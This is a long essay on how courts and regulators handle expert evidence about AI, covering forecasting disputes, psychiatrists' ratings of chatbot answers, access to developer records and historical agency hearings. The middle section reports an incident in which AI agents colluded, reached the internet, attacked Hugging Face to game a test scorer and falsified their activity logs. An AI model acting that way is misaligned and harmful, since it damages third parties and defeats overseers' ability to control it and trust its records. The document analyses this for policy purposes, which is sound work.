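The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. An experiment that settled one group's main question might not change the other group's views, so a joint statement would have to list each side's cruxes separately. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue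 about them.

The two groups disagreed partly about timing. Both thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. They gave similar chances to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The groups would therefore look fairly close in a hearing about whether AI could ever be very dangerous, but far apart in one about the next few decades.

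Each group also thought it would learn a lot from whether people it trusted changed their minds. That is often sensible, because a respected colleague may have learned something new. But it means that ten witnesses from the same circle may give a judge much less information than ten independent witnesses would, as in the calculation with correlated errors.

The project had no ground truth, so it measured whether participants converged but not whether they became more accurate. The organisers also chose participants for their strong disagreement and asked them about something that may be decades away. A narrower dispute might be easier to settle. But no company was paying these participants to win a case.

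### How earlier forecasts have fared

The same institute had run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores its forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups clearly beat educated members of the public.

Both groups also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models scored much higher than either group expected on three well-known tests, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2022 the experts predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. A compromise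 at the midpoint of the two forecasts, or closer to the superforecasters', would have been more than seven years late.

If the two groups had written a joint statement in 2022, a reader might have taken their shared belief that gold in the mathematics contest was at least eight years away as its most reliable part. But a judge can't tell from the record whom to believe about extinction, because the groups' overall accuracy was similar and being wrong about the contest is only weak evidence about a forecast for 2100.

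Better agreement would also leave much of the uncertainty in place. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts on a wide range of questions about AI. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If a meeting brought every expert to the same view without teaching them anything new, that second half would remain, and a joint statement that gave only the agreed figure would leave it out.

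Experts can also agree on a measurement but disagree about what it implies. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters because people disagreed about what tests of AI's ability to do AI research meant for the future. Some expected automated research to transform the economy, and others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

### Psychiatrists who agreed on the form but not the standard

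Experts can also disagree when they assess the same AI output. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers that language models had given to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then separately scored every answer on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

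The researchers measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. ICC values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. They also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

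| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
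| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All ratings pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Agreement was lowest on boundaries, a rating of how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 out of 5. A colleague gave 170 of the answers a 4, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

Interviews showed why. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the model reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues trace the wider disagreement to three clinical frameworks, which respectively emphasize avoiding harm, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. Averaging the scores would produce a standard that none of the three psychiatrists holds.

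The explanation is convincing for boundaries but less certain for harm. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats high scores on the harm factors as indicating more harm. If 5 was best throughout, the strict psychiatrist considered the answers safer than the other two did, and the account of that psychiatrist's framework would have to change.

The study also doesn't show that the 90-minute session failed, because nobody measured agreement before it. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so some of the variation may come from psychiatrists who would have scored the same answer differently on another day. Reliability coefficients are also low when the items differ little in quality. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help and warn that it might only produce conformity. They may be right, but they didn't test a longer session.

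The psychiatrists differed most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over answers about ADHD. A regulator who used expert ratings to decide whether a chatbot was safe would therefore get the least agreement on the answers where a mistake could do the most damage.

### What a joint statement can narrow

A joint statement can narrow a disagreement when the experts have used different data, definitions or assumptions, or when one has made a mistake that the other can demonstrate. The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries is partly this kind of disagreement. They could agree on which answers tell the user that the model is an AI and not a professional, then leave a regulator to decide whether every answer must do so. This would probably resolve most of their disagreement about individual answers without either having to give up their clinical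 philosophy.

An expert meeting can only record a disagreement over how cautious a chatbot ought to be, or over what will happen in 2100. Experts also differ over whether history or theory is the better guide to a technology without precedent, and they did not settle this in eight weeks. In such cases, it is useful to record each expert's probability, the main reason for it, the evidence that would change it and a date by which that evidence could exist. The regulator can then set a date to review the dispute instead of treating it as permanent.

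Partisanship also limits what expert meetings can achieve. In Perillo and colleagues' study, joint reports left the experts as far apart as before. Collecting each expert's private estimates before and after the meeting would at least show whether they had changed. Colorado's confidentiality rule could still protect what the experts said during the meeting.

The agreed points need checking too. A joint statement should list the data and assumptions both experts rely on, such as METR's task times, so the judge can ask someone who had no part in producing them to examine them.

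## Access to models and records in recent AI disputes

In most disputes about frontier AI, the developer controls the model, the records of what it did and much of the expertise needed to interpret them. Opposing experts on a panel can ask whether the developer's account is consistent, but they can't check the data behind a joint statement without access to that data, so they may have no way to find out whether the account is true.

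Adding more experts doesn't make up for limited access to records. If six experts sign a joint statement about a set of logs that only one of them has read, the judge sees six signatures, but five of them add nothing to the evidence because those experts are relying on the one who read the logs.

### Seven kinds of access

In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Sarah Cen, Hannah Ismael and Lucia Zheng examine lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. Claimants often face what they call "privatization of proof", in which a private party controls the evidence and can require claimants to show that it matters before they see it, even though they can't show this without the evidence.

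Cen and colleagues' clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples for criminal trials. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to give a defendant its source code, partly because expert testimony and published studies already supported the program. Much of that evidence came from its developer, Dr Perlin, who had a financial interest in TrueAllele and testified for the prosecution. A New Jersey court granted access in 2021, after noting that Perlin had written six of the seven studies offered as validation. The defence there could also cite an audit of a similar program, FST, which had found an undocumented design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. That audit was possible only because another court had ordered disclosure of FST's code. Cen and colleagues count 24 proceedings in which defendants sought TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order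 disclosure in 21.

A panel would not have helped the California defendant much. An opposing expert could have questioned Perlin about his published method, but would have needed the code to find an error like the one in FST.

Cen and colleagues list seven kinds of access that a developer usually has and its opponent lacks. The table applies their list to the Hugging Face intrusion. It draws on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

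| Kind of access | What it allows | What the outside investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Testing a system on chosen inputs | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Data | Examining what the developer used to train and test a system | Training was outside the agreed scope |
| Documentation | Learning why the developer made its design choices | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
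| Logs | Seeing how a system behaved | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board |
| Expertise | Asking for the right records and answering technical claims | Their own, plus help from OpenAI staff |
| Computing power | Running large tests and analyses | Free credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth |
| Infrastructure | Using the developer's tools and systems | No direct access, but they could ask OpenAI for data |

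One kind of access can often substitute for another. A developer that refuses to release its source code might provide design documents and supervised tests instead. The transcripts at OpenAI partly made up for the lack of access to the model, because they included the agents' written reasoning. But with only transcripts, the investigators could not change the instructions and see whether the model would behave differently.

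### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test for deciding how much access a party should get. The judge first compares each side's access in all seven categories. The request goes forward only if the claimant cannot prove the claim with its present access but could prove it with the developer's.

The judge then works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim, and uses it as a baseline. The request passes if

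benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access.

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is what the developer might lose, taking into account how likely the loss is. Suppose the minimum access is worth $200,000 to a claimant and carries an expected loss of $50,000 for the developer, a ratio of 4. A request to search the training data, worth $1 million with an expected loss of $200,000, has a ratio of 5 and passes. A copy of the whole model, worth $50 million with an expected loss of $100 million, has a ratio of 0.5 and fails. (These figures are invented.)

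In the third step, the developer can offer an alternative, which must be equally useful for proving the claim and must not lower the ratio. It can also keep its records secret and let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from their absence. Based on Shin's model of arbitration, this could work well, provided the judge knows the developer is better informed.

Cen and colleagues illustrate the test with a publisher that sues a developer because its model reproduced paywalled articles. The publisher would need, at minimum, to be able to query the model. It might also want to query versions released before an article appeared, because an old model that can't reproduce the article would suggest that the newer one had copied it. If the developer has retired the old models, it could offer a search of the training data instead.

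The test improves on asking whether a company's trade secrets outweigh a claimant's needs, but its calculation has weaknesses. Replacement cost is a poor measure of how much a record would prove. A huge dataset can be expensive to copy and have little to do with the dispute, so a judge would have to rely on the other two steps to exclude it. The developer also knows far more than anyone else about the risk of disclosure, so the same imbalance of information affects the test.

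Panel hearings could be useful at this stage. Before either side had seen the confidential material, both sides' experts could probably discuss the narrow technical question of whether a search of the training data can replace an old model.

### Three views of the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face could examine its own systems and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on commercial AI models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face rebuilt the timeline with an openly available model on its own hardware. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face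 disclosed the attack. Until then, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the break-in but could not explain why it happened.

OpenAI had by far the widest access to the models and records. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers the models' training, their unauthorised communication from May onwards and the company's response. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation. The account includes some embarrassing facts. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

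Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

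The agreed scope also excluded safeguards, the extent of the security damage and OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident. Their work therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring, if it had been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A panel could ask OpenAI's expert how the company reached that figure, but an opposing expert would need access to the monitoring system and the original records to test it.

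### How much of the record the investigators had

On their first visit, the investigators worked with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. The company later added about 200 more and supplied the full set of message-board entries late on the last day. During the second visit, the investigators' analysis suggested that these transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated the share at roughly 30%. On the third visit, it provided almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that the investigators could understand. The investigators already had some of these transcripts.

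They tested the final set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to a specific action and six to an agent in the set, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The result supports a slightly weaker claim, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of missing messages extends to about 5%. The test is still far better evidence than the company's word that nothing important was missing.

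The extra visits changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had successfully faked small parts of their own activity records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries. The agents were apparently trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The fakes the investigators found were obvious tests, and subtler ones could have escaped notice. A panel that met after the first visit could have debated the selected transcripts carefully without knowing that any records were false.

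The investigators also had too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although the same model had taken part in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that took time to catch. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, and thought its summaries might be too charitable to the agents.

### Where the two reports agree, and where they infer

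The two August reports agree on the main events. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, pooled their discoveries and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Many had tasks that seemed impossible. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI's version checked only the answer.

Some of the differences come from definitions. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the permitted method. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted answers that agents reached by forbidden methods. Two experts could probably resolve this difference at an expert conference.

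The reports also give different impressions of how often agents held back. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to join in and concludes that some ethical boundaries remained active. Wijk and colleagues also found refusals, but report that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. A judge who read only the quotations could easily overestimate how much restraint the agents showed.

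The agents' motives are harder to establish. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an edit to one published account later replaced strong language about an answer key with more cautious wording. OpenAI's August report still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

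The investigators' evidence includes a software analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so at least 86 had both. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they acknowledge that an agent might want another agent's records for either reason.

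A better argument for their view is that most of the agents already had the correct answer and kept going because they thought the scorer would reject it. OpenAI describes the same behaviour, so the two reports are closer than their summaries suggest. But both infer motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted.

Researchers could help settle the question by giving the same tasks to two groups of agents in a secure environment and truthfully telling one group that only the answer counts. If far fewer agents in that group tried to break out, that would suggest the scorer was the main motive. The result would matter in practice because clearer instructions might prevent attacks motivated by the scorer but not the other kind. Only OpenAI could arrange this experiment with the model mainly responsible, and it has quarantined that model.

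### Harms that seldom reach a judge

The Hugging Face intrusion had an identifiable victim, which makes it easier to bring to court than most AI safety problems. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 559 American federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in disputes involving AI. The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in the legal process, such as error-prone filings written by a chatbot. Another 135 were about intellectual property and 86 about consumer protection. Only 38 mainly concerned harmful conduct, a category that includes negligence and physical injury.

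Yu and colleagues started from a list of AI policy problems that included safety and certification, but found no litigation on that subject. In the public AI incident database they used for comparison, 261 entries (about 26%) concerned safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The two sources don't measure the same thing, since an incident can be reported without anyone having grounds to sue. But the comparison suggests that federal judges have had little practice weighing expert evidence on AI safety.

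Many cases end before a judge considers what the AI system did. A defendant may argue that the court lacks jurisdiction, that the claimant has no concrete injury or that a contract requires arbitration. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that a federal law protecting internet platforms barred claims about the company's recommendation algorithm, so it never decided whether the algorithm had contributed to the terrorist attacks at issue. Yu and colleagues do not count how often cases end this way, and their collection leaves out state courts and cases that settled without a written opinion. Early dismissals are still a problem for panel hearings, because a court that dismisses a case early has no reason to convene a panel.

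Negligence law also usually requires actual harm. If OpenAI's agents had found a way into Hugging Face and stopped there, the evidence about their behaviour would have been almost as important for safety, but there might have been no lawsuit in which to examine it.

Courts that consider an automated system may accept only partial access to it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score at sentencing even though the defendant could not examine how the software calculated it. He could challenge the score and the information that went into it. The court also required a written warning about the software's limits, including the lack of a validation study on people in Wisconsin. Judges can use the warning to treat scores with caution, but they cannot use it to determine whether a particular score is wrong.

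### What better access would cost

A court can let a few named experts read confidential material and forbid them to share it. This is probably the best starting point for a panel, as long as the named experts include some from each side. But researchers outside the case cannot repeat the analysis, and an expert may struggle to explain a conclusion to the client paying for it.

If the experts need to discuss those records, the judge can close that part of the hearing so that they can challenge each other over the details instead of hinting at them in public. But outsiders often notice what a small group has missed, and secrecy removes that check. The court could publish an edited record with a statement, like the one in Wijk and colleagues' report, of whether anything important is missing. The judge, not the developer, should have the final say over what to remove.

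Tests run on request reveal less. An expert specifies a test, the developer runs it, and both sides see the results. Dr Reed and Dr Dunn asked for this when they proposed repeating METR's tasks with the loopholes closed. However, the developer has to preserve the relevant version of the model, and its opponent needs a way to confirm that the developer ran the right test.

The *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much work it can take to search a company's training data for evidence. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual computers for the search. The *Times* said it had spent more than 150 hours on the work when one machine lost the programs and search results stored on it. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the system. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million claims, by OpenAI's count.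 According to Cen and colleagues, the court appears to have decided that OpenAI should search for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching sequences of six words. This is much more practical, but it can miss paraphrased articles or copies on other websites.

An independent audit can collect evidence before anyone sues, while the records are fresh. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of AI incidents to cover root causes in training and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. A panel could use an audit as a shared starting point, but should not treat its findings as settled. If the auditor received a biased selection of records, every expert who relies on the audit will repeat the error.

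All these remedies work better if the experts can estimate how much they haven't seen. Tracing 100 random messages provided such an estimate at OpenAI. A court could require a developer to provide a complete index of its records, let the experts choose a random sample, and ask them to report in the joint statement how much of it they could find. It could also have each expert mark the points they had personally verified.

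### Experts without ties to developers

Access to models and records is of little use without experts who can interpret them. Cen and colleagues warn that AI companies increasingly employ these experts, leaving few who are independent. TrueAllele is an extreme example, since one man developed the program, wrote most of the studies supporting it and testified about its results.

The investigators at OpenAI were much more independent. They took no payment, and their report contains plenty that OpenAI would rather not have had to publish. But they relied on the company for data, free computing and permission to enter the building. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer, even if nobody mentions it.

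Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude most of the people who know enough to help. The NeurIPS proposal described earlier would bar academic reviewers who had taken money from a frontier developer in the previous two years. A court that adopted this rule would have to decide whether $400,000 of free computing counts as money. If it does, the rule could disqualify the outsiders who know most about the Hugging Face intrusion.

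It would be more practical to require every expert to disclose employment, shares, funding, free services, confidentiality agreements and any right a company had to edit their work. The judge could then divide the questions among the experts. Someone with close ties to a developer may be the best person to explain how its systems record an agent's actions. A statistician who has never worked in AI could judge whether a sample of those records is complete, and a security specialist from another industry could assess much of the damage. Courts would need independent AI experts for fewer questions, mainly those about why a model behaved as it did and whether it would do so again.

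## Panel hearings in regulatory agencies

A regulatory agency can often obtain records that an outside expert in a lawsuit never sees. Depending on its legal powers, it may demand documents, inspect a product or order new tests, and it can act before anyone suffers harm. It can also employ its own specialists, whereas most judges have to learn the subject from the parties' witnesses.

A regulatory agency may be on one side of the dispute. It can propose a rule, collect the evidence for it, defend it at a hearing and then decide whether to adopt it. A panel hearing needs a chair whom the experts on both sides trust, and they may not all trust an official whose agency wrote the proposal.

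American agencies have tried several kinds of hearings on technical disputes since the 1960s. None was a full panel hearing, but the records show which issues benefit from live questioning and how much depends on what officials do before and after it.

### One product or a whole industry

American law treats a decision about particular people differently from a rule for everyone. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court held that landowners had a right to a hearing before the city charged them for paving a street. Each landowner's charge depended on facts about that owner's plot. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic*, the Court held that Colorado could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing each owner. The increase affected too many people for each to have a hearing, and they could still vote against the officials responsible.

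AI regulation involves both kinds of decision. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon exceeds 24 hours concerns one model, and Dr Reed and Dr Dunn could usefully question each other about it. Cross-examining Dr Dunn cannot settle whether the law should set the threshold at 24 hours or 48, because that depends on how much risk and cost the public will accept.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, made a similar distinction in 1972. In *Procedures for the Adoption of Rules of General Applicability*, it advised Congress never to require trial-type procedures for questions of policy or "broad or general fact", but accepted that they might suit issues of specific fact.

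The line is harder to apply to AI than to street paving. The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is a general fact, but experts could still test each other's calculations of it. ACUS objected to trial-like procedures in which lawyers examine one witness after another. A half-day discussion of a single calculation would be much less burdensome.

### Twenty weeks on peanut butter

In 1958 Procter & Gamble introduced Jif, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found to be only 75% peanuts. The next year the FDA proposed that anything sold as peanut butter should be at least 95% peanuts, which it later reduced to 90%. The manufacturers' association wanted 87%. The food law entitled objectors to a formal hearing, which *When does it stop being peanut butter?* (Boyce, 2016) describes in detail.

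The hearing began in the autumn of 1965 and ended the following spring. FDA's *Food Standard Innovations*, part of the agency's own history, reports that it lasted 20 weeks and produced nearly 8,000 pages of transcript. An appeals court upheld the 90% standard in 1970, 11 years after the first proposal.

Lawyers could challenge each expert's qualifications and each piece of evidence before it entered the record. The parties offered rival "surveys" of what people expected peanut butter to be, based on cookbooks, patents, factory practices and market research. But no survey could prove that requiring 90% peanuts was right and 87% was wrong. An FDA official later remarked that the industry would have argued for a lower figure whatever the government proposed. Ruth Desmond, co-founder of a consumer group called the Federation of Homemakers, was bargaining too, and joked that the group was holding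 out for 95% to get 90%.

Desmond's part in the hearing is the best argument for its openness. She had no lawyer, but the FDA let her cross-examine witnesses. When a lawyer for Procter & Gamble suggested separating the technical evidence from the consumer evidence, Desmond objected that this would be unfair, and the hearing examiner let her stay for both. She later asked a manufacturer whether the long delay was getting consumers used to peanut butter with fewer peanuts. The examiner praised the question, which a panel restricted to food chemists might never have raised.

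The FDA struggled with slow hearings for years. Hamilton reported in *Rulemaking on a Record by the Food and Drug Administration* that two recent proceedings had taken more than ten years. ACUS issued a recommendation under the same title in 1971 and concluded that the law required procedures poorly suited to general rules. Until Congress changed the law, ACUS wanted the FDA to take most testimony in writing, hold a conference to record the exact areas of disagreement, and limit cross-examination to those areas.

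Those proposals resemble the joint statement and agenda of a panel hearing, except that lawyers would do most of the work of narrowing the issues. The FDA held two conferences to decide which issues to discuss at the peanut butter hearing, so a preliminary meeting is not enough. Someone also needs the authority to remove questions that testimony can't answer.

### Cross-examination at the Federal Trade Commission

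The Magnuson-Moss Act, in force from January 1975, let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) make rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, but required it to hold a hearing first. If the FTC decided it needed to resolve a disputed factual issue, interested people could cross-examine witnesses on that issue. Congress hoped this would expose mistaken assumptions behind the rules.

Congress also asked ACUS to evaluate the procedure. ACUS relied on a study by its consultant Barry Boyer, *Trade Regulation Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission* (1979). Boyer found that many of the proceedings had not fully achieved the Act's aims of making rulemaking more systematic and public participation more effective, according to ACUS's *Hybrid Rulemaking Procedures of the Federal Trade Commission* (1979).

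By April 1979 the FTC had started 20 proceedings and finished three, one of them by withdrawing the proposal. Between 1963 and the Act, it had conducted 35 proceedings using written comments, and it did not have to allow cross-examination. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the hearings, because the FTC began 16 of the new proceedings in little more than a year, under an unfamiliar law and without enough specialist staff.

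Much of the delay came after the hearings. In *Trade Regulation Rulemaking Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty—Federal Trade Commission Improvement Act* (1980), ACUS followed eight proceedings that had reached the commissioners for a final decision. On average, more than 27 months passed between the end of the hearing and the commissioners' first meeting about the rule. Staff had to work through enormous, badly organised records with little guidance from the commissioners about which issues mattered.

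ACUS thought the FTC should have used the procedure to narrow the theories and factual issues at each stage. Instead, notices often left out the reasoning and evidence behind a proposal, so opponents had to argue against every possible justification. The word "unfair" did little to help them work out which facts were relevant. ACUS concluded that such procedures work only where fairly detailed legal or technical standards limit the inquiry, and advised Congress not to rely on them to control an agency with broad powers.

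Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, agreed with that advice but explained the failure differently. He counted 11 procedural requirements in the Act and thought that 10 had generally worked, including published reasons, written rebuttals and oral argument. He mainly blamed excessive cross-examination, which the FTC had the power to restrict but didn't.

ACUS and Davis may have been describing the same failure, because the FTC couldn't limit cross-examination to the necessary issues until it knew what those were. Officials also had a legal reason to allow too much cross-examination. A court could overturn a rule if the FTC had refused cross-examination that was necessary for a fair decision, but not because unnecessary cross-examination had made a hearing tedious.

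The Act let the FTC pay the costs of participants who represented a neglected interest and couldn't afford to take part. This worked better than the Act's critics expected. ACUS found that these participants supplied useful data and expert testimony, and cross-examined witnesses effectively. Small AI research groups would need similar support, because preparing for a hearing takes time and their opponents have large legal departments.

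The FTC also had trouble with neutrality. In 1978 a federal judge disqualified its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, from a rulemaking on children's advertising because he had publicly criticised such advertising. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1979. It held that an official making a general rule need not be as impartial as a judge, and should be disqualified only on clear evidence of an unalterably closed mind. An official who meets that standard could still be a poor chair for an expert panel.

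The FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice* (2021) changed the procedure for Magnuson-Moss rulemaking to make it more efficient. *The FTC and Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking*, from the think tank American Action Forum, explains that the FTC's chair replaced its chief administrative law judge as chief presiding officer. The agency now sets the agenda, chooses who can testify and decides what is open to cross-examination. American Action Forum is critical of the change. The new procedure should help the FTC narrow the issues, and not doing so was the main failure in the 1970s, but it also gives the agency control over how its opponents can challenge it.

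### The scientists' board on aspartame

In July 1974 the FDA approved aspartame, a sweetener developed by G. D. Searle. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how some amino acids harm animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. They gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA set up a Public Board of Inquiry of three outside scientists. The FDA had never used this procedure before.

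Serious doubts about the records of Searle's animal studies delayed the board. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) reports that the agency suspended its approval while auditors checked 15 studies. The auditors took more than two years and concluded that the studies were authentic. Checking the records first was sensible, because debating what the data meant would have been pointless if the data were false.

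Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods all nominated candidates for the board. The acting commissioner chose a brain scientist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist. The board heard testimony for three days in early 1980 and gave its decision in the autumn. It agreed with Searle that aspartame would not cause brain damage at the expected levels of consumption. But it found that the rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours, and withdrew approval until further tests were done.

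The tumour dispute depended on how often rats of this strain develop brain tumours without aspartame. The board gave considerable weight to published studies with rates below 1%. In Searle's key studies, 7 of the 356 untreated rats (about 2%) had brain tumours. If the true rate were 0.7%, the highest of those published figures, a group of 356 rats would have 7 or more tumours only about one time in 70. The board concluded that the mismatch was too great for Searle's studies to be adequate evidence of safety.

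In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board and approved aspartame. He preferred figures from the National Cancer Institute, which had found tumours in 8 of 368 untreated rats (2.2%). Those rats were the same strain as Searle's, came from the same supplier and were examined by the same laboratory. He therefore saw nothing unusual in the tumour rate of Searle's untreated rats, and compared the treated rats directly with them. One study seemed to show more tumours at higher doses, but he thought this depended largely on a single unusual tumour that aspartame probably had not caused.

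Hayes's argument about the comparison group is persuasive. But he also cited evidence the board had never considered, including a Japanese study that he admitted the hearing participants had not criticised. If Hayes had reconvened the board for a day, Olney could have questioned the study's authors, or at least its methods. Because Hayes did not, his decision rested partly on evidence that had not gone through the hearing process he praised.

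According to UPI (1987), three statisticians on the six-member FDA team that advised Hayes disagreed with him and were not convinced that Searle had proved aspartame safe. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had adequately followed its approval process and found no evidence of pressure on the commissioner. These findings answer the charge of impropriety, but they don't establish that he interpreted the rat studies correctly.

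Later research supports Hayes's conclusion that aspartame is safe. In 2006 Unhee Lim and colleagues found no link between aspartame and brain cancer in almost half a million older Americans. However, the board had decided only that Searle, which had the burden of proof, had not established safety with the evidence available in 1980. It had not claimed that aspartame causes tumours in people, so the later study doesn't show that the board judged the evidence badly.

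A regulator that asks independent experts for a finding on frontier AI could end up in the same position. It would need to decide beforehand whether the finding is binding and what an official has to do before rejecting it.

### The science court

The aspartame board was probably the closest any agency came to a science court. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967. He later chaired a presidential advisory task force that turned the idea into a detailed procedure, published in 1976.

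An agency would first identify a scientific dispute that affected a decision it faced. It would then fund a "case manager" for each side, who would put together a team of scientists. The judges would be respected scientists from neighbouring fields, so that they could follow the evidence without having a position to defend. Either case manager could object to judges they considered biased.

Each side would list the factual claims it thought important, and the other would accept or challenge each one. A mediator would try to reword the disputed claims so that both sides could accept them. The judges would hold a public hearing on any claims still in dispute, where the scientists would cross-examine each other under a referee. The judges would then publish their conclusions and the uncertainty around them, but would not recommend a policy.

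The lists of accepted and challenged claims would serve the same purpose as a joint statement. But the case managers would still be advocates, whereas experts on a panel are supposed to help the decision-maker even if this hurts their own side.

Critics doubted that judges could separate facts from values. For example, choosing which risks to put before the court would already favour some policies over others. Many also worried that the public would treat a provisional finding as a verdict, or that scientists would argue to win instead of exploring what was still uncertain. Supporters replied that scientists already mixed facts and politics when they advised governments, usually where nobody could question them. They argued that a public procedure would make this mixing easier to see, and that later research could still overturn its findings.

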